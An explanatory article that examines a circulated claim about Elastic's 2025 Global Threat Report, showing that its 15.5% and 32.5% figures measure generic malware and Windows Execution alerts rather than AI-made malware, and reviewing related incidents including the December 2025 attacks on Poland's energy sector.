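# Elastic's report of a rise in AI-generated malware

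## What did Elastic report, and what do its terms mean?

Malware is software written to harm a computer, steal from it or give an attacker control of it. In January 2026 a claim circulated that the software company Elastic had reported that malware made with artificial intelligence (AI) had risen 15.5% in a year and nearly doubled on Windows, to 32.5%, with hospitals, energy grids and banks as the targets. Brandsit's *AI democratises cybercrime. Windows on target for hackers*, an undated article on a Polish business site, has the same figures in almost the same words.

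Elastic published both numbers, but neither measures AI-made malware. The 15.5% is a rise in malware that Elastic labels "generic" because it fits none of its specific classes, and Elastic thinks AI probably drove the rise. The 32.5% is the share of Windows alerts that involved one attacker tactic, running malicious code on a machine, regardless of whether a person or AI wrote the code. Elastic doesn't mention hospitals, energy grids or banks in its four main findings.

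### Elastic and its yearly report

Elastic sells software for searching and analysing large amounts of data. Customers use it to add search to their own products, monitor their computer systems and defend those systems against attack. Elastic has thousands of corporate customers, including more than half of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American companies by revenue. Its security product runs on customers' laptops and servers, where it detects and blocks malicious programs. Customers can choose to send the resulting alerts and event records, known as telemetry, back to Elastic.

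Elastic Security Labs, a research team at the company, uses the telemetry to produce a yearly Global Threat Report. Elastic (2025) published the 2025 edition, the fourth, on 8 October 2025. It covers June 2024 to July 2025 and draws on customer telemetry and on public and third-party data. In the press release, Elastic cites both "hundreds of millions of events" and more than a billion data points, but doesn't say how the two units relate.

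The report is both research and marketing. The press release that announced the findings on AI also presented Elastic's own product as a way to detect "AI-created and other malware". This is normal in an industry where the companies that sell the defences also hold most of the data, and it doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to distinguish Elastic's counts from its explanation for them.

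The data are limited to organisations that run Elastic's software and agree to share. In its *2024 Global Threat Report* (2024), Elastic put this group at tens of thousands of entities "in practically every industry" and warned that the mix of systems sending telemetry fluctuates. Its methods also change, sometimes with large effects. In the 2023 edition, 92% of malware infections were on machines running Linux, an operating system common on servers; a year later the figure was 32.20%. Elastic said the drop was partly due to changes in how it processed its telemetry, since the earlier count had included events it could attribute only weakly. Differences between editions may therefore reflect changes in counting rather than in attackers' behaviour.

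*What the 2025 Elastic Global Threat Report reveals* (Kerr, 2025) mentions a new section on malware and attacker behaviour seen outside the company's telemetry. On the report's download page, Elastic (2025) describes this material as baselines for comparison with the customer data, so it provides a partial check on that data.

### The four main findings

Kerr, who heads Elastic Security Labs, sums up the report's 2025 edition in the same four points as its executive summary (Elastic, 2025).

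- On Windows, the tactic of running malicious code, which specialists call Execution, made up about 32% of malicious behaviour. That is roughly double its earlier share, and it put Execution ahead of Defense Evasion, the tactic of avoiding detection.
- In the cloud, meaning computing services that customers rent over the internet, more than 60% of security events came down to attackers trying to get in, to stay in or to steal login details.
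- Generic malware rose 15.5%.
- More than one in eight of over 150,000 malware samples had the purpose of stealing data from web browsers. A sample is one distinct malicious file.

Kerr calls the rise in generic malware "a trend likely influenced by adversaries using large language models (LLMs)", the AI systems that produce text and program code on request. Kerr says attackers use them to produce simple but effective tools quickly. As the word "likely" indicates, AI's role is the researchers' explanation for the rise and isn't something the figure measures.

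This is also a change from Elastic's view a year earlier. *Threat trends SOC leaders should know* (2024), its leaflet for the heads of security teams, said that generative AI "did not increase the amount or impact of attacks we observed", while noting a minor rise in threat volume. The full 2024 report mentioned research on AI-built malware that could adapt itself, and added that the technology had "yet to see wide adoption".

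### One attack from start to finish

One ordinary attack can illustrate most of the terms in Elastic's report. Suppose an employee looks for a free video editor, lands on a copycat website and downloads what appears to be the installer.

The file is a trojan, malware that poses as legitimate software. By Kerr's figures, trojans made up about 61% of the malware samples in Elastic's 2025 data. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers don’t linger, they strike and move on*, a trade-press summary of the report, most malicious files arrived as programs or installation packages, often disguised as routine software updates. Kerr also points to ClickFix, a trick that uses a web page to get visitors to run a malicious command themselves, usually on the pretext of fixing a fault.

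Once the fake installer is on the disk, a security product can inspect it before anyone opens it. In the simplest check, the product computes the file's hash, a fingerprint of its contents, and blocks the file if the hash is on a list of known malware. But changing one byte of the file changes the hash, so this check catches only exact copies. A signature is more flexible because it describes a pattern of text or bytes that recurs across many versions of the same malware, such as an unusual error message or code that the developer keeps reusing. Elastic writes its signatures in a format called YARA, makes them public, and applies them to files on disk and to programs already in memory.

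If no signature matches and the employee double-clicks, the installer may install a working video editor, but in the background it also starts a loader, a small program that brings in and starts other malware. ESET, a Slovak security company, describes a loader called CloudEyE, which criminals rent as a service and use to deliver ransomware (malware that locks up a victim's files for money) and programs that steal passwords. Another loader, GhostPulse, accounted for 12% of signature matches in Elastic's 2025 data. Some loaders, such as Donutloader, which Elastic found in its 2024 data, run the next program directly in memory without saving it to disk, so products that scan only files can't detect it.

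Once the loader starts to act, it can be caught by the other main method of detection, the behaviour alert. This is a warning triggered by what a program does, whatever its code looks like. For example, an installer that quietly launches a script to fetch a program from an unfamiliar server is acting suspiciously even if nobody has seen that installer before. Elastic links each of its ready-made behaviour rules to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue sorts methods by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim. An alert about the script would come under Execution. If the loader then hid its code inside another running program, known as process injection, an alert about that could come under Defense Evasion.

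The last stage is the infostealer, malware that collects passwords, cookies and other data. Some cookies keep a user logged in, so a thief who copies one may be able to enter the account without the password. GhostPulse often delivered the infostealers Lumma and Redline, each of which made up 6.67% of signature matches in Elastic's figures. A signature for Lumma could still stop the attack at this point by matching the program in memory. A behaviour rule could also stop it, since few legitimate programs other than the browser need to read the browser's saved passwords. ATT&CK lists reading those passwords under Credential Access.

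If nothing stops it, the infostealer sends the stolen data to the attacker, who may have no interest in the employee's company. Access brokers buy stolen logins and resell them to other criminals, who use them to enter corporate cloud accounts. This trade connects the browser finding with the cloud finding.

Elastic can count such an attack in two separate sets of statistics. In the 2024 edition, whose methods it described in some detail, Elastic used signature matches for the breakdown by malware type and behaviour alerts for the breakdown by tactic. The video-editor attack could therefore add one or two entries to the malware figures and three or more to the tactic figures. This also means that Execution's 32% is a share of alerts, many of which can come from a single attack.

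Elastic labels malware by the signature it matches. If a loader matches a signature for GhostPulse, Elastic records it under that name. If it matches only a broader signature that marks it as malicious without identifying a specific class, Elastic counts it as generic. In 2024, Elastic defined generic threats as "broadly identified threats that do not fit specific malware classifications" and gave as an example the work of a new, aspiring malware developer. It also acknowledged there that any such classification is subjective and varies between companies.

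Neither method shows whether a person or an LLM wrote the code. Two loaders that do the same thing will set off the same Execution alert whoever wrote them, and either could match a generic signature or a specific one. Elastic's executive summary sketches an attack much like this one that begins with AI-generated malware, but Elastic writes only that an attacker *can* use such malware. The sketch illustrates how the four findings might fit together and doesn't describe a case that Elastic investigated.

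### AI-written, AI-calling and AI-branded malware

People use "AI malware" for things that have little in common technically. The same fake video editor can show the differences.

If the attacker asked an LLM to write the loader, the result is AI-written malware, meaning that a model produced some or all of the code. The finished file needs no AI to run and behaves like any other loader. According to IT Security Guru (2026), the security company CrowdStrike found that a criminal group it calls PUNK SPIDER had used AI-generated scripts to speed up the theft of login details and to erase the traces of a break-in. People have long written scripts for both jobs.

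AI-calling malware depends on a model while the attack is under way. The infostealer would fit this description if, once running, it sent an LLM a description of the machine and asked which documents were worth taking. CrowdStrike's example is LAMEHUG, which it attributes to FANCY BEAR, a hacking group linked to Russia. LAMEHUG contains prompts, the written instructions that a user would normally type to a chatbot, and uses them to automate exploring a victim's system and gathering documents. Geller (2025), in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*, reported that Google had found at least five malware families (groups of samples that share code or a common origin) using AI to "reinvent themselves and hide from defenders". Malware of this kind has to carry or fetch its prompts and connect to a model. Investigators can look for signs of both, which a finished AI-written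 loader need not contain.

Finally, the attacker might advertise the fake program as an AI video editor, or put the name of a popular chatbot on it, because that is what people are searching for. This is AI-branded malware, and it may involve no AI. The brand is there to lure victims, like a bank's name in a fraudulent email. Discussions of AI and malware still include it. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), a study from the security company Palo Alto Networks, has the subtitle "From Brand Abuse to Agentic Execution". A headline figure for "AI-enabled" threats therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it includes AI-branded malware.

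The labels can overlap. A fake chatbot app, for example, could contain a loader that an LLM wrote and an infostealer that calls another LLM. Elastic's explanation for the rise in generic malware covers only AI-written malware, specifically simple loaders and tools that attackers have LLMs write for them. Of the possible uses of AI in malware, this one is the most likely to leave no sign in the finished file that a model was involved.

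## What do the figures 15.5% and 32.5% measure?

The 15.5% is the growth of generic malware from the 2024 edition of Elastic's report to the 2025 edition. Most of the uncertainty about this figure arises because Elastic often writes "%" for both percentage points and relative increases. A move from 8% to 10%, for example, is a rise of 2 percentage points but a relative rise of 25%. The 15.5% is probably in percentage points, which would take generic malware from about 8% of detections to about 23.5%. The 32.5% is Execution's share of behaviour alerts on Windows in the 2025 edition.

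### Three readings of the 15.5%

Elastic wrote in its press release that generic threats "jumped 15.5% in the past year", without giving the level before or after. Elastic (2025) repeated the number in its executive summary, again without a starting level.

The previous edition, Elastic (2024), gives the starting level for generic malware, which made up 8.03% of malware detections. Trojans made up 82.03%, and cryptominers, which use a victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker, made up 4.39%. Ransomware accounted for 2.10%, backdoors (hidden ways back into a machine) for 1.01%, and everything else for 2.44%. A 15.5% rise from 8.03% can mean three things.

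The 15.5% figure could be a relative rise in generic malware's share of detections. That share would then have grown from 8.03% to 9.27% (8.03% × 1.155), or from about one detection in twelve to about one in eleven.

The 15.5% figure could be a rise in percentage points. In that case, the share would have almost tripled, from 8.03% to 23.53% of detections, or nearly one in four.

The 15.5% could also be a rise in the number of generic detections, with 115 or 116 in the 2025 data for every 100 in the 2024 data. That alone wouldn't determine how generic malware's share of all malware detections changed. If all malware detections also grew by 15.5%, the share would still be 8.03%.

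Generic malware hardly changed if the increase is relative, but its growth is one of the largest changes in Elastic's malware data if the increase is in percentage points.

### Why percentage points fit best

The best guide to what these figures measure is how Elastic described changes a year earlier. In the 2024 edition, Elastic reported that trojans had risen from around 61% of malware to 82.03%, and called this a "21% increase". That is the difference in percentage points, whereas the relative increase was 34%.

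Elastic (2024) did the same with attackers' tactics in an infographic about that edition. It listed an 8% increase in Persistence, the tactic of keeping access to a machine through restarts and password changes, and a 3% increase in Credential Access. Elastic's infographic for the 2023 edition put Persistence at 7.98% of alerts and Credential Access at 5.60%. A year later they were at 15.28% and 8.40%. Persistence had nearly doubled and Credential Access had grown by half, so the 8% and 3% can only be rough differences in percentage points. If Elastic also reported percentage-point differences in 2025, generic malware reached about 23.5%.

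The other 2025 figures fit this reading. According to Kerr, trojans fell back to about 61% of malware samples, down 21 points from the year before. Because shares add up to 100%, other categories must have gained those 21 points. Help Net Security reports that the most common types in the 2025 edition were, in order, trojans, generic threats, rootkits (malware that hides itself or other malware deep in the operating system) and cryptominers.

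If generic malware gained 15.5 of the 21 points, the combined share of the categories ranked below it grew only from about 10% of detections to about 15%. If generic malware reached only 9.3%, their combined share tripled to about 30%. Generic malware ranked second, so no lower category could have exceeded 9.3%, and at least four would be needed to reach 30%. That is possible, especially if Help Net Security left a large "other" category out of its list, but Elastic doesn't mention such a striking change in its summaries.

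Elastic reports "explosive growth" in infostealers. On the report's download page, Elastic says they made up more than 25% of the malware it detected. They can't be a separate category in this ranking, because at that share they would rank above generic malware on either reading. Elastic probably counts most of them as trojans.

This argument assumes that the trojan figures for the two years are percentages of the same thing. Kerr's 61% is a percentage of malware samples, but the 2024 categories are based on signature matches, and a single sample can produce matches on many machines.

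The main evidence against the points reading is on Elastic's threat-research page, where Elastic rounds 15.5% to 16% and writes that this many "more generic threats were detected", which is a claim about the number of detections. That wording and the points reading could both be right only if the total of all malware detections shrank to 39% of its earlier size. This is because the generic share would have grown by a factor of 2.93, from 8.03% to 23.53%, while the number of generic detections grew by a factor of only 1.155. A simpler explanation is that somebody at Elastic reworded a change in share as a change in number while shortening the findings for the web page.

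Elastic's public summaries include the rise but not the resulting share, so 23.5% is an inference. It has better support than 9.3%, but quoting it as Elastic's own figure would be inaccurate.

### A share can rise while the number falls

Even if the 23.5% figure is right, generic malware may not have become more common. Suppose there are 1,000 malware detections one year, and 8% of them, or 80, are generic. If there are only 300 detections the next year and 23.5% of them, about 70, are generic, the share has almost tripled but the number of generic detections has fallen. If the total had stayed at 1,000, 23.5% would have been 235 detections.

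A reader would need the total number of malware detections in each year to tell these cases apart. Elastic's descriptions of its data are too loose to provide it. Elastic cited "billions of security events" in the 2024 edition and "hundreds of millions of events" in the 2025 press release, which might suggest a much smaller base in 2025. But it cited "billions of data points" on its research page for the 2025 edition. The company may have counted different things or described the same things loosely.

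Shares can also shift because a single common program falls out of use. Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool that security testers use to imitate attackers, and criminals often use stolen copies. It accounted for 27.02% of signature matches in the 2024 edition, more than any other malware family. In the 2025 press release, Elastic put it at about 2%. Elastic had noted "significant overlap" between its trojan category and a group of common families that included Cobalt Strike, so the tool's decline may explain much of the trojans' fall from 82% to 61%.

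A drop in Cobalt Strike detections would also have raised the share of everything else. If Cobalt Strike fell from 27% of matches to 2% and the number of all other detections stayed the same, the total would shrink by about a quarter, and generic malware would go from 8.0% to 10.8% without one additional detection. That is a relative rise of 34%, more than twice the reported 15.5% if that figure is a relative increase. If the figure means percentage points, the drop explains less than 3 of the 15.5 points, so something else must have happened as well.

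### What the 32.5% counts

The Execution figure is easier to define: it is the number of alerts under Execution divided by the number of all behaviour alerts.

In its 2024 infographic, Elastic attributed 72.09% of Execution activity on Windows to command and scripting interpreters, programs such as PowerShell that carry out typed or scripted commands. Another 25.64% involved the Native API, the operating system's low-level functions, which malware can call directly. These categories describe how the code ran and don't show whether AI wrote it, so the 32.5% figure doesn't measure AI-generated malware.

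The 32.5% figure is a share of alerts, not attacks, although Elastic writes on its research page that 32% of attacks on Windows "focus on execution". Almost every attack that uses malware has to run malicious code at some point. If every attack set off exactly three alerts, one each for Initial Access (the tactic of getting in), Execution and Defense Evasion, then Execution would make up 33% of the alerts, even though 100% of the attacks involved it.

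Elastic also gives several figures for the 2025 share. The press release has 32.5% in its opening and 32% in its list of findings. The executive summary has 32.1%, Kerr writes "more than 32%", and the download page has "a third". Rounding explains most of these differences, but not the one between 32.1% and 32.5%, which is too small to affect any conclusion.

A more serious problem is that Elastic may not have compared the same operating systems in both years. Its 2024 share for Execution, 15.61%, covers Windows, Linux and macOS together. Elastic lists the 2025 figure under a Windows heading in the executive summary, but calls it a share of "all observed activity" on the download page. If the 2025 figure covers only Windows, the doubling could come partly from that change in coverage.

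The 2024 edition's figures limit how much difference this could make. Windows accounted for 92.73% of behaviour alerts in that edition. Out of every 1,000 alerts, about 927 came from Windows and 73 from other systems, and 156 were for Execution. If all 156 came from Windows, Execution's share on Windows was 156 out of 927, or 16.8%. If all 73 alerts from other systems were for Execution, only 83 of the Execution alerts came from Windows, and the share there was 9.0%. The true Windows share for 2024 lies between these limits. Even from 16.8%, a rise to 32% is a factor of 1.9, so Execution's share roughly doubled from one edition to the next, whichever machines Elastic included.

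### Execution was almost as high in 2023

Most of the doubling was a return to an earlier level. In the infographic for the 2023 edition, Elastic put Execution at 29.20% of alerts across all endpoints, the computers on which its security product runs. The share fell to 15.61% in 2024 and rose to about 32% in 2025, a net gain of about 3 points over two years.

The 2023 figure agrees with the following year's report, where Elastic said that Defense Evasion, Execution and Persistence had together made up "more than 81%" of behaviours the year before. The three shares in the 2023 infographic add up to 81.06%.

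Elastic paid little attention to the fall at the time. In the 2024 edition, it wrote that Execution had "remained prevalent" at around 16%. The infographic lists changes since the previous year in Credential Access, Persistence and Defense Evasion, but omits Execution, which had changed more than any of them.

The table sets out the shares by edition. A dash means that Elastic's public summaries give no figure.

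| Share | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, of malware detections | at most about 17% (inferred) | 8.03% | about 23.5% (points reading) or 9.3% (relative reading) |
| Trojans, of malware detections | about 61% | 82.03% | about 61% |
| Cryptominers, of malware detections | 21.80% | 4.39% | – |
| Linux, of malware detections | 92.1% | 32.20% | – |
| Execution, of behaviour alerts | 29.20% | 15.61% | 32% to 32.5% |
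| Defense Evasion, of behaviour alerts | 43.88% | 38.99% | 23% |
| Initial Access, of behaviour alerts | below 5.6% | 4.88% | around 19% |
| Windows, of behaviour alerts | 94.2% | 92.73% | – |

Elastic published the first edition of its report in 2022, and its later summaries repeat little from that edition. But they show that Defense Evasion was already ahead of Execution in 2022, because Elastic wrote that the order changed in 2025 for the first time "since we began reporting".

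The 2024 figures for Trojans and Execution both look unusual. Trojans went from 61% to 82% and back to 61%, while Execution went from 29% to 16% and then to 32%. Elastic's two headline comparisons for 2025 both use 2024 as the baseline.

Other changes in the tactics were more lasting. Defense Evasion fell in both years, from 43.88% to 38.99% and then to 23%. Initial Access stayed near 5% through 2024 and then roughly quadrupled to 19%. In the 2025 edition, Execution and Initial Access together gained about 30 percentage points, while Defense Evasion lost 16 and the remaining eight tactics lost about 14 combined.

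Kerr takes this to mean that attackers now focus more on gaining an easy foothold and running further malicious code quickly, and less on hiding than they used to. The popularity of ClickFix would fit that explanation. Getting a visitor to run a malicious command counts as Execution in ATT&CK, and the trick works equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the command.

The shares could also have moved without any change in what attackers do. Elastic keeps adding rules, and its 2024 edition credited the data customers share with "hundreds of new protections". If most of a year's new rules concerned Execution, the same attacks would produce more Execution alerts. Removing a few Defense Evasion rules that raised many false alarms would also increase Execution's share. If the number of Execution alerts had stayed constant, all other alerts would have had to fall by about 61% to lift Execution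 from 15.61% to 32.1%. Rule changes alone are unlikely to have caused that increase, but they could have contributed.

### Changes in how Elastic counts malware

The malware shares are harder to compare across editions than the tactic shares. Behaviour alerts came overwhelmingly from Windows in both 2023 and 2024, so the tactic shares cover much the same population of machines. Malware detections shifted from mostly Linux to mostly Windows over the same period. In 2022, neither system accounted for more than 54.4% of them. In the 2023 edition, Elastic recorded 92.1% on Linux and 5.7% on Windows, and in the 2024 edition, 32.20% on Linux and 66.12% on Windows.

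A swing this large also affects the categories. Elastic attributed it partly to removing events that it could attribute only weakly. The fall in cryptominers from 21.80% to 4.39% is one likely example of the effect. Criminals often install cryptominers on Linux servers, so removing doubtful Linux detections would have removed many of them. The trojans' share would then have risen automatically. Elastic explained that rise by "a small but broadly-distributed number of trojanized applications", and both causes may have contributed.

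In the 2024 edition, Elastic also restricted its malware statistics to signature matches for "named malware families". This affects the 15.5%, because counting only named families should lower the generic share. It is unclear why the generic category remained in the statistics. Elastic seems to have treated "Generic" as a family name, since it lists "Generic" as a family with 5.01% of matches, but that doesn't explain why the category has 8.03%.

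If Elastic loosened the restriction in 2025, the reported figure for generic malware would have risen even if customers' machines encountered the same amount of it as before. Elastic's summaries of the 2025 edition don't mention the restriction. This may be the most important gap in the evidence, because the headline is based on the generic malware category.

The generic share in the 2023 edition would help show whether 8.03% was unusually low. Elastic's summaries don't include it, but it can't have been more than about 17%, because trojans made up about 61% and cryptominers 21.80%. Elastic also listed "Generic" among the ten most common kinds of malware on Linux that year, when Linux supplied nearly all the detections. If the generic share was near 15% in 2023, it fell in 2024 and rose well past its 2023 level in 2025. If it was nearer 5%, it grew in both years, and much faster in the second.

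Some of the 2025 malware shares may come from a small base. Elastic's press release gave 9.33% of signature events to Remcos, a ready-made program for controlling other people's computers, alongside the 12% for GhostPulse and the 6.67% each for Lumma and Redline. To two decimal places, these shares equal 7, 9, 5 and 5 parts in 75. Shares of millions of matches would rarely come out so evenly, and the family shares in the 2024 edition, such as 27.02% and 18.23%, show no such pattern. Elastic may have counted something less numerous than individual matches, such as distinct signatures or groups of related cases. With a base of 75, one additional case moves a share by about 1.3 points. It is unknown whether the category shares have the same base, but if they do, a difference of 15.5 points would come from about a dozen cases.

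The 15.5% and 32.5% figures come from the 2025 edition, and Elastic has released newer findings since. *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (Pogorelec, 2026), published on 9 November 2026, thirteen months after that edition, covers an Elastic report about attackers who misuse trusted AI and IT tools to steal login details and gain remote access to businesses.

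## How did the claim about hospitals, energy grids and banks arise?

Elastic's researchers suggested AI as a likely cause of the rise in generic malware, but in its publicity Elastic described the malware itself as AI-generated. Brandsit then applied that description to the Windows figure as well. The list of sectors comes from Przemysław Wójcik, the president of a Polish company that is Elastic's partner, and has no basis in the findings that Elastic publicised.

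### How the wording changed

Elastic published its report and its main press release on 8 October 2025. An Australian release and a trade press article, SecurityBrief Australia's *AI-driven cyberattacks surge, targeting Australian organisations* (2025), followed a day later. The table compares their wording with Kerr's and Brandsit's.

| Date | Source | What rose by 15.5% | What nearly doubled on Windows |
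|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, with the report | Kerr | generic threats, a trend "likely influenced by" attackers' use of LLMs | Execution's share of attacker tactics |
| 8 October 2025 | Elastic, press release | generic threats, "typically loaders built using AI" | "malicious code execution" |
| 9 October 2025 | Elastic, summary above the Australian release | "AI-built malicious loaders" | "malicious code execution" |
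| 9 October 2025 | SecurityBrief Australia | "AI-constructed malicious loaders" | "execution of malicious code" |
| no date | Brandsit | malware "created with the support of AI" | the share of "such threats" |

In its executive summary, Elastic presents the finding as cautiously as Kerr does, but in the accompanying advice to customers it drops the word "likely" and warns that the increase in "AI-generated threats" dramatically raises the amount and variety of malware they face. It therefore recommends relying less on signatures and more on behaviour analysis and AI-driven detection, which it also sells.

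In a bigger change, the press release describes the whole category of generic malware as "typically loaders built using AI", including the malware that Elastic was already finding a year earlier. Kerr had offered an explanation only for the increase. Assuming AI caused the entire increase and wrote none of the older malware, AI-written files would make up about 66% of the category if generic malware rose from 8.03% to 23.53% of detections, and "typically" would be roughly accurate. If it rose only to 9.27%, they would make up about 13%, and "typically" would be wrong. Elastic gives no count of AI-built loaders in its summaries, and it mentioned neither loaders nor AI when it defined generic threats in 2024.

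American trade journalists repeated the sentence word for word, as in Security Today's *AI is Supercharging Old-School Cybercriminal Tactics* (2025), published on 13 October.

In the summary above its Australian release, Elastic also dropped the word "generic" and said only that "AI-built malicious loaders" jumped 15.5%. The release itself has the same sentence as the American one, but someone who reads only the summary can't tell that the number is for a category of malware that Elastic couldn't classify.

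The Australian summary also presents breaches at the airline Qantas, the bank CommBank and the telecoms company Optus as examples of what happens when attackers "turn to AI to scale and automate their operations", without explaining what AI had to do with any of them. The best-known breach at Optus happened in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. SecurityBrief Australia names the same three companies, so the list probably comes from a note publicists sent journalists with the release.

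SecurityBrief Australia reported "an increase in more generic cyber threats", which turns the name of Elastic's category into an ordinary adjective. It added that attackers often enhance well-known malware such as Remcos with AI-generated code, but nothing in Elastic's release supports that.

Brandsit widened "loaders" to malware in general, but its more serious error concerns Windows. Elastic wrote in its press release that generic threats jumped 15.5%, "while malicious code execution on Windows nearly doubled to 32.5%". Brandsit kept the number, the doubling and the operating system, but replaced "malicious code execution" with "such threats", which in its text means threats made with AI. It thus presented the share of alerts for one tactic as AI's share of the malware on Windows.

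Brandsit's opening paragraph gives yet another version of the claim, that AI has nearly doubled the number of malicious programs on Windows. Elastic reports no such doubling in its summaries. Brandsit reproduced the findings on browser data and cloud accounts with little distortion, so the error looks more like a careless paraphrase of the press release than an attempt to exaggerate. Translation may have contributed, since the category label on the English page is still in Polish.

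Brandsit's article has no date. It must be later than 8 October 2025. It may be earlier than late January 2026, because it names energy first among the sectors under attack but doesn't mention the sabotage of Polish energy sites on 29 December, about which ESET (2026) published its first findings in January. That omission is weak evidence, however. No other Polish or news-agency version of the text is known, so it is unclear whether the January claim came from Brandsit or whether the claim and the article share a source, such as a statement that Wójcik's company sent to several outlets.

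### Where the sectors came from

The sectors appear in a single sentence of Brandsit's article, where Brandsit paraphrases Wójcik, the president of AMP S.A., Elastic's partner in Poland. According to this paraphrase, Wójcik said that isolated attacks had given way to "mass campaigns targeting critical infrastructure", and named energy, finance and health care. Wójcik could have been referring to Elastic's data, the experience of AMP's customers or the news.

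The version that circulated in January changed health care to hospitals, the energy sector to energy grids, and finance to banks. The new words are more vivid but narrower. For example, "hospitals" excludes Change Healthcare, which Brandsit used as its example from health care.

Elastic doesn't break its findings down by the victims' industry in the press release, Kerr's post or the executive summary. If the full report had figures for attacks on hospitals or banks, Elastic's publicists would probably have used them, since the Australian summary mentions well-known victims from elsewhere.

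Campaigns aimed at critical infrastructure would also fit poorly with how Elastic's researchers see the attacks. In the company's press release, Kerr describes "waves of opportunistic attacks with minimal effort". Opportunistic attackers break in wherever a password works or an employee runs a malicious file, so their victims would include hospitals and banks along with other organizations.

Wójcik may still be right that these sectors come under heavy attack, but the claim needs support from another source, because AMP is Elastic's partner and stands to gain when companies in those sectors worry about their defences.

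### Change Healthcare and MGM Resorts

Brandsit supports the claim with two American cases. Both attacks took place before June 2024, when the data for Elastic's 2025 edition begin, so neither can have contributed to the 15.5% or the 32.5%.

Change Healthcare processes medical claims and payments for much of the American health system. In May 2024, Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress how criminals had broken into its network. On 12 February, they used stolen login details to enter a portal that gave staff remote access to their work computers. The portal didn't require multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. The intruders moved through the network, copied data and, nine days after getting in, set off ransomware. UnitedHealth paid them $22 million in bitcoin.

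Brandsit puts the losses at $870 million, close to the $872 million that UnitedHealth reported for the first quarter of 2024 alone. By the end of the year, the cost had reached about $3.1 billion. Brandsit also calls the ransomware "automated", but all ransomware encrypts files automatically. Witty attributed the break-in to a stolen password and a missing safeguard, and AI isn't necessary to explain either.

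MGM Resorts runs hotels and casinos, so it isn't in any of the three sectors. Members of Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young, English-speaking hackers, attacked it in September 2023, reportedly by phoning the company's IT help desk and posing as an employee. In a filing with American regulators the following month, MGM estimated the damage to its earnings at about $100 million, plus less than $10 million in one-off costs. Brandsit's figure is therefore about right.

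Brandsit attributes the MGM attack to "AI-supported social engineering", meaning that AI helped the attackers deceive people. The FBI and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, described Scattered Spider's methods in November 2023. Its members called and texted employees while pretending to be IT staff, sent them login requests until somebody approved one, and took over their phone numbers to receive security codes. An AI-cloned voice could help with such calls, but MGM didn't report one.

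On banks, Brandsit says only that criminals posing as courier companies have used the infostealers Lumma and Redline to take over many Polish bank accounts. Elastic counts both under their own names, so they aren't part of the rise in generic malware that it linked to AI.

### The attack on Poland's energy sector

The best evidence for Wójcik's statement comes from Poland. CERT Polska, one of the country's three national cyber incident response teams, investigated a series of attacks that took place on 29 December 2025. The targets, according to its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, were at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attackers chose a day of snowstorms and low temperatures, and demanded no ransom. CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson.

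At every farm, the attackers got in through a FortiGate device, which combines a firewall with a gateway for remote access. Its login page was open to the internet and didn't require multi-factor authentication. The attackers reset the devices afterwards, so CERT Polska couldn't recover complete logs and doesn't know exactly how they broke into them. Some of the devices had gone unpatched for long periods. Operators in the industry often reuse the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so a single stolen password could have given access to many of them.

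Behind the gateways, much of the equipment still had its default passwords. Most of the farms had Hitachi controllers, which the grid operator uses to monitor and control a site. The attackers logged in to these controllers and installed a corrupted version of the built-in software, with 240 bytes of invalid data at the program's starting point. The controllers then crashed and restarted in an endless loop. On another manufacturer's controllers, the attackers ran a command to delete every file. They also changed the passwords and network addresses of other devices to slow repairs.

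The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska, losing all 30 farms at once wouldn't have destabilised the Polish power system. The phrase "energy grids" is therefore too strong even for this attack, although the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms.

Between March and July 2025, an intruder explored the large heat and power plant's network, paying particular attention to industrial control systems, and stole the company's database of encoded passwords. CERT Polska suspects, but couldn't confirm, that the same intruder attacked the plant late in the year.

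On 29 December, the attackers tried to run DynoWiper, malware that destroys data, on the plant's computers. Antivirus scanning didn't recognise the file, but a behaviour-based security product caught it with canary files, decoys that trigger an alert when a program starts to change them. The product stopped the malware on more than 100 machines where it was already running. ESET, whose software was on the machines, found that the attackers rebuilt the malware twice that day, probably without success. In *DYNOWIPER*, Elastic Security Labs later showed Elastic's own product stopping the malware with canary files.

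The most serious physical effect became public only in August 2026. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the attackers had also entered a smaller heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 residents. They shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system, which stopped the combined production of heat and electricity. The operators reacted quickly, and residents didn't lose their heating. In January, ESET had written that it knew of no successful disruption.

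The attackers had reached the smaller plant through a private APN, a closed part of a mobile-phone network that connects an organisation's equipment. A faulty setting allowed any device on this network to contact any other. To CERT Polska's knowledge, nobody had observed a real attack by this route before. CERT Polska found the same setting at many Polish organisations and believes it is widespread abroad.

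CERT Polska did find signs of an LLM, but in the malware from the manufacturing company, which was a target of opportunity with no link to the other victims. There the attackers used a different wiper, which CERT Polska named LazyWiper. It is a script, a program that remains readable as text. The function that damages files differs from the rest of the script in structure, style and indentation, and it contains nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write.

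The function overwrites 32 bytes, skips 16 and repeats, which ruins about two thirds of each file. Skipping bytes looks like an attempt to save time, but the function handles files so inefficiently that overwriting them completely would have been faster. CERT Polska concluded that an LLM had probably generated the function. In discussing who was responsible, it attributed most of the script to an LLM and said the script had no distinctive features, which made it useless for identifying the attackers.

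Neither CERT Polska nor ESET reports any sign of AI in DynoWiper. This is some evidence that AI was not used, because CERT Polska noticed such signs in LazyWiper and would presumably have mentioned them here too. But DynoWiper was compiled, which means its readable code was translated into instructions for the processor. Compiling removes comments and indentation, which were among the main clues in LazyWiper. DynoWiper does contain a visible error, a missing space in the name of a Windows folder. CERT Polska calls it the attacker's mistake, but an LLM could have made it too.

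Much of the damage at the wind and solar farms didn't depend on specially written malware. An attacker who can log in to a controller with a default password can delete its files with one command. CERT Polska thinks the attackers' work was at least partly automated. An LLM might have helped with the automation or the planning, but there is no evidence that one did.

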